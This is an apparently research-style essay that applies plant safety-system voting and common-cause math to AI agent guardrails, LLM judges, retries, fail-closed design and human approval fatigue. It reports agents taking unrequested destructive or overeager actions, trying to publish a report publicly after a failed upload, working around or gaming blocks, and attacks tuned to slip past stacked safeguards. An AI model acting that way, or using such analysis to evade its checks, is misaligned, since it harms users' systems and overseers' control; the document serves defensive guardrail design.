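If the trip rates are per hour, a single device trips spuriously about once in 25 years, the 1oo2 pair once in 13 years and the 2oo3 group once in 13,000 years. The 2oo3 rate is so low because a second device has to fail before anyone repairs the first. Kenexis's figures fit a repair time of about 72 hours.

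If technicians test both devices at the same time, both are most likely to be faulty just before the next test, so they fail together slightly more often than their average failure probabilities suggest. The 1oo2 formula therefore gives a larger value than (λτ)²/4, the square of λτ/2.

Kenexis recommends a single device wherever it meets the targets for both safety and spurious trips. A 1oo2 pair suits a function that needs more safety and can tolerate twice as many spurious trips. A 2oo2 pair is acceptable only where the safety requirement is low, because it doubles the probability of failure on demand. A 2oo3 group does well on both safety and spurious trips but is the most expensive and complex option.

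Ye's general rule is that an arrangement that is MooN for safety is (N − M + 1)ooN for avoiding spurious trips. In a 2oo5 arrangement, for example, two false readings are enough for a spurious trip, so at least four of the five sensors must read correctly to avoid one. The faulty ISA formula that Ye found was for 2oo4, and it did not treat it as 3oo4 for spurious trips.

### Voting on judgements

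The same rule applies to a guardrail. Suppose *N* detectors make independent errors, each with the same *f* and *m*, and the guardrail blocks an action when at least *M* of them flag it. A spurious block then takes *M* false flags, and a missed hazard takes *N* − *M* + 1 misses:

f of the vote = Σ C(N, k) f^k (1 − f)^(N − k), for k from M to N

m of the vote = Σ C(N, k) m^k (1 − m)^(N − k), for k from N − M + 1 to N

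C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* detectors out of *N*. The formulas reduce to 1 − (1 − *f*)² and *m*² for 1oo2, and to *f*² and 1 − (1 − *m*)² for 2oo2.

The next table uses detectors with an *f* of 5% and an *m* of 10%. For comparison, the last column gives the *m* of a single detector whose threshold is moved to match the vote's *f*, assuming bell-curve scores.

| Arrangement | *f* | *m* | *m* of one detector at the same *f* |
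|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 9.75% | 1% | 5% |
| 2oo2 | 0.25% | 19% | 45% |
| 2oo3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 31% |

Voting among independent detectors achieves much more than changing one detector's threshold could, because each detector adds evidence. In 10,000 actions with ten hazards, one detector would make about 500 spurious blocks and miss one hazard on average. Three such detectors, with two required to agree before blocking (2oo3), would make about 72 spurious blocks and miss 0.28 hazards on average.

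Even so, the improvement is far smaller than in a plant. Requiring two votes instead of one cut Kenexis's spurious trip rate by a factor of about 1,500, but it cuts *f* by a factor of only 20. A spurious trip in the plant then requires a second device to break by chance within a few days of the first, whereas a guardrail's detectors all judge the same action at once, and each wrongly flags about 5% of harmless actions.

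### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one cause that makes several devices fail together, such as a wrong calibration that technicians apply to all three sensors. Engineers describe it with a factor β, the share of a device's failures that affect every device in the group. For 2oo3, Ye's full formulas are:

PFD = [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ / 2

STR = 6[(1 − β)s]²r + βs

Kenexis's figures leave out the β terms. A β of 5% would raise its 2oo3 spurious trip rate to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 27 times as high, or one trip in roughly 490 years instead of 13,000. Nearly all of the new rate comes from the common-cause term, βs, and when that term dominates, adding devices barely changes the result. Ye notes that the PDS method handbook therefore uses βs alone for every arrangement that needs two or more votes.

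Common-cause failures also raise the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example with three pressure transmitters voting two-out-of-three (2oo3) and a common-cause factor β of 10%. The group's PFD is 0.000236, and common causes account for about 93% of it. IEC 61508 requires engineers to multiply β by 1.5 for a 2oo3 group, which raises the PFD to 0.000344.

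Detectors can share errors in the same way. Suppose 40% of each detector's misses are hazards that every detector misses, and 40% of its false flags are harmless actions that every detector flags.

| Arrangement | *f*, independent | *f*, 40% shared | *m*, independent | *m*, 40% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 9.75% | 7.9% | 1% | 4.4% |
| 2oo2 | 0.25% | 2.1% | 19% | 15.6% |
| 2oo3 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.1% |

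Shared errors weaken the benefit of each vote and slightly reduce its drawback. A 1oo2 vote is meant to reduce misses, but its *m* is more than four times as high as it would be with independent detectors. Adding more detectors of the same kind could never bring *m* below 4%, because 4% of hazards get past all of them. For 2oo2, which is meant to reduce spurious blocks, *f* is about eight times as high as with independent detectors. Detectors can share more of one kind of error than the other, so a team has to measure shared misses and shared spurious blocks separately.

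Researchers usually measure correlation instead of β. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that judge the same input:

Probability that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example with 40% shared misses, ρ is about 0.38.

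Detectors can be correlated without sharing a defect, because some hazards are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of hazards are easy and each detector misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each detector misses 82%. Each detector then misses 10% overall. Even if the detectors err independently on any given hazard, 6.8% of hazards get past both, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

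### How independent are language-model judges?

The formulas require a measured correlation, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than blocking actions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 across all pairs.

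Kohli then used a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish to convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

Effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With *k* = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

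The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94% of items, and all nine judges would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

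Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Ambiguous sentences explain only some of the correlation, since the nine judges were still worth just 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

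Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence among weaker models. They created ten judges by using two styles of prompt with each of five small open-weight models. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a request. The judges' average correlation was 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

More capable judges were more accurate but less independent of one another. On a shared set of 400 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small one was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

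Even so, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate, at 91.5% of comparisons, than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weak judge can make different mistakes from the others simply because it makes many more of them, so Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### Measurements on action guardrails

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Yang, the developer of AgentTrust, directly measured how often detectors miss the same hazardous agent actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. The detectors were AgentTrust's rules, by then 174 text patterns, and four language-model judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). The table below also counts an action as caught if the detector refers it to a person.

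| Detectors | Misses of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If either detector can block an action, adding the rules to Opus works about as well as the independence formula predicts, but adding Haiku works much less well. The correlation between the two Claude judges is about 0.43, close to Kohli's average for a very different task.

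Yang summarises such results as the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

Equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

When a referral counts as a miss, any two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1. A judge from another developer, DeepSeek, was no more independent of the other judges than the Claude models were of each other. Miss rates varied widely between model versions (Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 hazards and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21), but two judges were still far more alike than a judge and the rules.

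Combining detectors that miss different hazards reduces misses when one flag is enough to block an action, but increases them in a 2oo2 vote, where both detectors must flag it. Under 2oo2, Haiku and Opus would miss 15.9% of hazards, while the rules and Opus would miss 22.7%, because a hazard gets through if either detector misses it.

The miss rate of a majority vote can also be calculated from Yang's counts. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 hazards, and Sonnet missed 95. Because 69 hazards were missed by at least two of the three, a majority vote would miss 12.3%, more than Haiku or Opus alone. If the errors were independent, it would miss about 4.3%. Replacing Sonnet with the rules would lower the 12.3% to between 5.5% and 7.3%. A majority vote can still reduce spurious blocks, but a team that adds two similar judges to catch more hazards may catch fewer.

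A detector's accuracy on its own poorly predicts how much it adds to a group. Yang formed every group of three from the four judges and counted how many of the hazards missed by each group another detector would catch. Referrals counted as misses. The rules caught 17 to 28, and the fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of hazards on its own, caught two or three more for each group.

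Several conclusions changed depending on whether referring an action to a person counted as catching the hazard. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of hazards if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. A guardrail that refers many actions to a person achieves the lower miss rate only if that person decides correctly.

These results do not prove that rules and judges are independent, because they did not meet the statistical standard for independence that Yang set before collecting the new judge data. The rules also missed 52.9% of 87 hazards in areas they had not been written for, such as cloud services and databases. A detector that misses half the hazards will still miss about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent. On another research team's set of risky shell commands, every detector missed most cases, and pairs of rules and judges were only about midway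 between complete overlap and independence.

### Auto mode's two stages as a vote

Because auto mode blocks only what both of its stages flag, its decisions follow a 2oo2 vote. The error rates Anthropic published in March 2026 show what the reasoning stage contributes:

| Test set | Flagged by the filter | Blocked after both stages | Share of flags released by the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
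| Harmless calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Real overeager actions | 93.4% | 83% | 11% |
| Synthetic exfiltrations | 98.2% | 94.3% | 4% |

The reasoning stage confirms 89% of the filter's flags on overeager actions but only about 5% of those on harmless calls, so its confirmation multiplies the odds that a flagged action is hazardous by about 19.

The rates do not measure how the reasoning stage would perform alone, because it never receives the actions that the filter allows. The filter missed 6.6% of overeager actions, and the reasoning stage allowed another 10.4% of the total. Alone, the reasoning stage would therefore miss between 10.4% and 17%, depending on how many of the filter's misses it would catch. If it would catch none of them, and would also allow every harmless action that the filter allows, auto mode would have the same error rates without the filter, which would affect only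 speed and cost.

Anthropic could run the reasoning stage on a sample of actions that the filter allows and measure how many of the filter's misses it catches. If it catches most of them, a better filter would reduce *m*. If not, both stages would have to improve on the missed actions.

The stages can make the same errors because they share a model and nearly all of their input. For example, both may treat a legitimate push to an unlisted company repository as a leak. Such errors probably make up much of the remaining 0.4%, since a false flag counts only when both stages raise it. Shared misses matter less, because a 2oo2 vote lets a hazard through if even one stage misses it.

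To reduce misses, Anthropic could let either stage block, but *f* would then be at least 8.5%. A separate detector that could block by itself would also reduce misses but add its own false flags. If a rule set caught half the hazards that auto mode misses and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions, auto mode's *m* would fall from 17% to about 8.5%, but *f* would rise from 0.4% to about 2.4%, or six times as many spurious blocks. A narrower rule set that wrongly flagged 0.1% would be worth adding even if it caught a tenth of the hazards that auto mode misses.

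### Choosing detectors that fail differently

The measurements suggest that a team should give choosing detectors that work in different ways priority over choosing models from different companies. Using different companies' models can still help, especially if a model would otherwise be checked by another from its own family. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies in which language models graded medical text. They argue that a model and a judge from the same family inherit the same gaps in knowledge, so the judge may approve an error that neither model recognises. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't show that an answer is correct.

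Auto mode and Auto-review both have this weakness, because each uses a company's model to judge that company's own agent. An overeager action reaches the guardrail only after the agent has judged it reasonable, and a similar model may judge it the same way. This could be one reason auto mode misses more real overeager actions than synthetic exfiltrations, although the real actions are also harder to recognise. Yang's results suggest that using another company's model as the judge would remove only part of the problem.

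Fixed rules and judges fail for different reasons. A rule that forbids deleting a named production database applies regardless of any argument that the user implicitly agreed, but it will miss a deletion written in a form its author did not foresee. A judge may recognise the unfamiliar form but still misread the user's consent. If either can block an action, narrow rules with almost no false flags are useful even when they miss most hazards, as Yang's blocklist did.

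A sandbox mechanically limits what an agent can do, but it is a second channel only for actions that the classifier also checks. In Codex's default setup, the sandbox and Auto-review cover different actions, so they do not vote together. If a team also sent sandboxed deletions to a reviewer, the arrangement would be 1oo2, because either the sandbox or the reviewer could stop a deletion.

Detectors can also receive different information, as auto mode's injection probe and classifier do. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either alone, but it has not published a joint miss rate. The probe also only warns the agent, so a better example of two votes would be a classifier that reads the user's messages and a system such as Caper, which observes what a command does. The classifier could catch a deletion that nobody requested, and Caper could catch one hidden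 inside a harmless-looking tool. Adding a person to approve commands helps less, since in Anthropic's August 2026 study people stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

Detectors that fail independently on ordinary mistakes may still fail together under attack, because an attacker looks for an action that passes them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven chatbot safeguards, including a guard model, a filter on unusual text and probes that read the model's internal activity. They first attacked the unprotected chatbot twice with the same method, and the two attacks' successes had a correlation of 0.62 across requests. They then adapted the attack to each safeguard and found no pair of safeguards whose failures had a correlation distinguishable from 0.62. The difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model.

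In this test, each safeguard faced an attack designed for it, so the correlation shows which harmful requests could get past both, not how often a single message would get past both. To measure that, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the safeguards together. From the separate results, they had estimated that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Their estimates of successful attacks were also too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. Separate results can mislead partly because some safeguards change the prompt, so the next one receives a different input than it did in its own test.

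## What happens after a block

The spurious-block probability (*f*) counts every spurious block equally, but one may only make an agent try once more, while another leaves a live system half changed. The harm depends on what state the block leaves the work in and whether the agent or a person can continue from there.

### Shutdown and restart in a plant

A trip takes a plant to a safe state that engineers chose in advance, but operators then have to restart the process. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study of refineries, in which half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

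The first figure goes back to a 1992 list of large property losses, and it probably compares numbers of incidents, not rates per hour. CSB also reports that most incidents happen during startup, although startups take up only a small part of a plant's life. If the hourly rate were only five times as high during startup, startups would have to take up more than a sixth of the time to account for most incidents. The hourly risk during startup is therefore probably much more than five times the normal risk.

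Insurance data show a similar pattern. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 analysis of major losses in the onshore oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Operational failures caused 57% of the losses, and 63% of those failures, or about 36% of all losses, happened during transitions such as starting up, shutting down or switching equipment. Startup was by far the most common trigger. None of these figures isolates restarts after a spurious trip, so they do not show how much risk one such trip adds.

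Two CSB cases show how an interruption can create a hazard. In 2001, a troubled startup at a BP Amoco plant in Georgia sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a waste tank, where it gave off gas and blocked the vent. Twelve hours later, the cover blew off as workers tried to open the tank, killing three of them. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Mississippi exploded five weeks after its shutdown. Staff thought they had isolated it, but leaking steam had kept heating 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside.

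*Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that people feel pressure to restart quickly after an unplanned shutdown. An emergency shutdown may also leave valves and equipment in different positions than a normal shutdown would, so the institute recommends reviewing the plant's readiness before any restart.

### The safe state of an agent task

When a guardrail blocks an action, files and databases stay as they were just before the action. Stopping there is fine if the action was the first step of a task, but it may not be if earlier steps have already changed those files or databases.

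A database migration is a series of changes to how a database stores its data. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode blocks migrations of production databases by default. Suppose a user explicitly asks for one, to move customers' addresses into a new table. The agent takes the company's website offline, creates the table, copies the addresses and then proposes to delete the old ones. The guardrail blocks the deletion because the user never mentioned it.

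No data are lost, but the website is still offline. If the agent brings back the old version of the site, customers will update their addresses in the old place and the new table will go out of date. The agent may also be unable to undo the migration, because removing the new table is another change to a production database, which the guardrail may block.

The safe state of an agent's task depends on the task, and someone has to choose it before the work starts. For database changes, one option is to submit them as a single transaction, which the database applies in full or not at all. The guardrail then judges all the changes together, before any takes effect. Auto mode also treats a chain of shell commands as one action, but the earlier commands keep their effects if a later one fails.

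Another option is to order the steps so that the website works after each of them. The agent could create and fill the new table while the site stays online, keep the two tables in sync, switch the site to the new one, and delete the old one as a separate job. If the deletion were blocked, the only effect would be that the old table kept using disk space. If a block interrupts the work, the agent or a person should check which steps have finished before continuing, much as AIChE recommends for a plant.

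### Stopping, asking or trying another way

The simplest response to a block is to end the session. But if errors are independent, auto mode's published rate of spurious blocks implies that most long sessions would contain at least one and end early, some in the middle of a migration.

The guardrail could instead ask the user to approve the action. The user can give consent that the classifier failed to find, but work pauses until they answer, and people often approve such requests without much scrutiny.

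Auto mode and Auto-review normally return the denial to the agent so it can try something else. In auto mode, Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI says the agent in Codex also receives the reviewer's reasons. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and otherwise must stop and ask the user.

In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next.

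Claude Code and Codex both limit the number of denials. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, but not the session total. Codex stops the agent's current turn, meaning its work on the user's latest message, after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews.

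The outcome is different if no user is present. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working, although the blocked action does not run, so it can finish the permitted parts of the job. However, Anthropic originally described the limits as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes for something the user would not want. The limits no longer stop such an agent in an unattended run.

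Independent spurious blocks would almost never trigger these limits. At an *f* of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless checked actions to collect 20 spurious blocks, and any particular three in a row would have about a one in 16 million chance of all being blocked. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. In that case, it makes sense to go back to the user, because another attempt would probably fail too.

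### How often agents recover

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent continued on a safer path after four of Auto-review's seven denials and stopped for the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues also report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They do not separate correct denials, where a safer path prevents harm, from spurious ones, where it is only a detour.

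The average delay from a denial depends heavily on what share of denials stop the work. Suppose a detour takes one minute and a stop lasts an hour, until the user returns. With four detours and three stops, the average delay is about 26 minutes, nearly all of it due to the stops. If the agent had found a detour for one more denial, the average would have been 18 minutes. That would save about as much time as eliminating a third of all denials.

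Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested whether feedback helps agents choose safer actions. The guardrail is made by their own company, Responsible AI Labs. Four models each worked through 400 scenarios in areas such as finance, email and system administration, for a total of 1,600 runs per setup.

| Arrangement | Unsafe tool calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | 70.2% |
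| Check before each tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Check, then a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 71.3% |

Letting agents revise their plans lowered the unsafe rate by only 0.6 percentage points, or about ten runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.614). In 31 revisions, no agent switched to another unsafe tool call. That is encouraging, but with so few revisions, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as 9%. The guardrail reduced unsafe calls by only about a quarter before any revision, so the 31 cases are weak evidence about the many hazards it missed.

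In a separate experiment, Verma and colleagues compared retries with and without feedback, using written answers instead of actions. They gave models up to three more attempts at 426 answers that had failed an automated quality check. Without feedback, 49.1% of the answers eventually passed, compared with 60.3% when the model received the checker's criticism.

In most sessions, recent versions of Claude Code give the agent only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", not a written reason. If explanations help with actions too, agents may recover from fewer blocks as a result. But a detailed reason could also help an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

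*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails built at the AI company Vectara that check whether a tool call has the right arguments, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool and whether the call is redundant. If a guardrail finds a problem, the agent receives the criticism and may retry twice. If the problem remains, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

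Without guardrails, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With them, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 (19.9%), while the guardrails wrongly blocked two of the 429 scenarios it had previously passed (0.5%). Most of the guardrails check whether the agent uses its tools correctly, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event, not whether an action is dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guardrails and graded the results, so the grader may have missed some of the same mistakes as the guardrails.

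### Why retries need a limit

Each new attempt at a hazardous action gives the guardrail another chance to miss it. If the guardrail judged every attempt independently, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts got through would be:

1 − (1 − m)^k

With auto mode's miss probability (*m*) of 17% for overeager actions, this gives:

| Attempts | Probability that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
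| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 98% |

Three attempts would let a hazard through 43% of the time, and a limit of 20 attempts would give hardly any protection by itself. In the earlier example of a company whose agents attempt ten unauthorised deletions a year, allowing three attempts at each would raise the number that get past the guardrail from 1.7 to 4.3 a year. The company's other layers would then need a combined failure probability of at most 0.012 instead of 0.03. Two independent layers that each fail one time in ten would still be just enough, with a combined failure probability of 0.01.

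Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier receives nearly the same conversation each time and will probably detect a hazard that it detected a minute earlier. If it always blocked the same 83% of hazards and missed the other 17%, retries would leave the probability of a miss at 17%.

The agent also changes its proposal after a denial. If it made an honest mistake, its next action may be harmless, leaving no hazard for the guardrail to miss. But agents sometimes try to get around a block, and their later attempts may be harder to recognise than the first, so even 43% could be too low. Trębacz and colleagues monitor Codex for attempts to game the reviewer, and OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials partly to discourage this behaviour.

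A team can measure the effect directly by counting how often an agent achieved the same harmful result later in the session after the guardrail blocked a hazardous action. The error rates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for single actions do not include these later harms. The team could also vary the retry limit by action, allowing several retries when the possible harm is reversible but referring an irreversible deletion to a person after the first block.

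### When the guardrail cannot decide

A guardrail that depends on a language model sometimes can't reach a verdict because the model is overloaded, the connection fails or the answer is unreadable. A *fail-closed* guardrail then blocks the action, and a *fail-open* one lets it run.

Plants usually fail closed in this sense. In a de-energise-to-trip design, electrical power or air pressure holds a shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the valve if the supply is lost. A cut cable therefore causes a spurious trip instead of leaving the plant unprotected without anyone noticing. Where a spurious trip would itself be dangerous, engineers may instead use an energise-to-trip design, which needs power to act, and monitor the supply for failures.

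The same choice determines which of a guardrail's error rates an outage increases. If the guardrail has no verdict for a share *u* of actions, the rates become:

Fail-closed: f + (1 − f)u

Fail-open: m + (1 − m)u

Suppose *u* is 1%, and 10,000 actions include ten hazards. At auto mode's published error rates, failing closed adds about 100 spurious blocks, which cost about $300 at the earlier price of $3 each. Failing open adds about 0.08 missed hazards, which cost about $2,500 at $30,000 each. Failing closed is cheaper in this example, and it also gives an attacker less reason to cause an outage. The two costs would be equal if each spurious block cost about $25, as it might if outages often left tasks half finished.

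Auto mode mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic, an action does not run automatically if the classifier is unavailable or gives an unreadable answer. Claude can continue with read-only work and try the action again later. If the conversation is too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user, or does not run the action if nobody is there to ask. In a newer arrangement, Anthropic's servers review the actions. The agent's turn then stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict, and an unattended run ends with an error.

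One check fails open. When a subagent finishes its work, the classifier reviews everything it did. If a separate safety filter blocks that review, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning to treat them as unreviewed and untrusted. This is less risky than letting an unchecked action run, because the classifier has already checked the subagent's actions one by one. But the main agent may still rely on contaminated results.

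*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent developer's guide to the Codex reviewer, reports that Codex also fails closed. It denies a request if the review times out, meets a software error or returns a malformed answer. In an early case, a cloud service error caused a review to finish without an assessment. OpenAI's developers fixed the cause and kept the rule that a request is not approved without a verdict.

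A guardrail should tell the agent whether it denied the action or failed to reach a verdict, because the right response differs. The agent should change its plan after a denial, but usually retry the same action after a brief outage. OpenAI reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Claude Code makes a similar distinction when a safety filter rejects the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. It tells Claude that the action has not been judged unsafe, but that Claude should move on to other work because the same conversation would trigger the filter again. Until version 2.1.225, Claude received the same message as for a real denial, and the filter's rejections counted towards the limits on repeated blocks.

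## What repeated approval prompts do to human review

When a guardrail refers an action to a person, that person becomes another detector, with their own spurious-block probability (*f*) and miss probability (*m*). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. People look for cues that something is wrong, and they can miss them because of a poor interface, too little time or a lapse in attention.

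An agent that asks for approval before every command is like an alarm that sounds whether or not anything is wrong. If one action in a thousand is hazardous and each prompt takes 20 seconds to read, a developer would spend about five and a half hours reading harmless prompts between one hazard and the next. A developer who expects every prompt to be harmless may demand stronger signs of danger before refusing, which has the same effect as raising a classifier's threshold. They may also stop reading the prompts, and then they can no longer tell hazardous actions from harmless ones.

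### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled comparison of human approval with auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

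Testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
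| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' *m* was therefore 86.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode. If either one could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone, for an *m* of 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only 6, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have looked less alarming to people too.

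Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with harmless prompts wearing down attention. But Anthropic does not say whether the position of the dangerous command was random. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among the late cases, and part of the decline would come from that difference between testers rather than from lost attention.

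The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next.

The study shows that these testers missed far more plainly dangerous commands than the classifier did, but its most important gap is that Anthropic reports no spurious-block rate for either. Auto mode's published *f* of 0.4% comes from a different set of actions, and nobody knows how many harmless commands the testers refused.

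Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to all sessions.

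### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving by reflex.

The approval rate is a poor measure of attention, because it hardly depends on *m*:

Approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + hm

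Here *h* is the share of prompts that are hazardous. If *h* is 0.1%, a perfect reviewer, who refuses all the hazardous prompts and no others, approves 99.9%, while someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. If the agent asks only about riskier actions and *h* is 1.4%, the perfect reviewer still approves 98.6%. Users who approve 97% refuse more often than the perfect reviewer would in either case.

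Of 10,000 proposed actions, users would refuse 300, but only ten would be hazardous at *h* = 0.1%, so most refusals must have other causes. A user may refuse a harmless command because they dislike the agent's approach or have changed their mind. Such a refusal is not a spurious block, since the user no longer authorises the action. The testers' failure to refuse dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention than any approval rate.

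Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, and nobody has planted hazards in plans to measure how many of them users catch.

Outlines of plans and previews of file changes also give people much more information to judge than raw commands do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information.

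*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. However carefully reviewers read this command or `make clean`, they can't tell from the command alone what it will do.

### Measuring both of a reviewer's errors

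*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both errors for people without a software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach (*m* = 40.4%) and allowed 94.1% of the required actions (*f* = 5.9%).

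These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, for several possible reasons. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of the prompts concerned overreach, and each one described the action in plain language. They had also just answered questions about whether they would want an assistant to take this sort of action.

Many of the misses may have been deliberate choices rather than lapses. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Some of them probably wanted the call. That explanation is unlikely to apply to Anthropic's dangerous commands.

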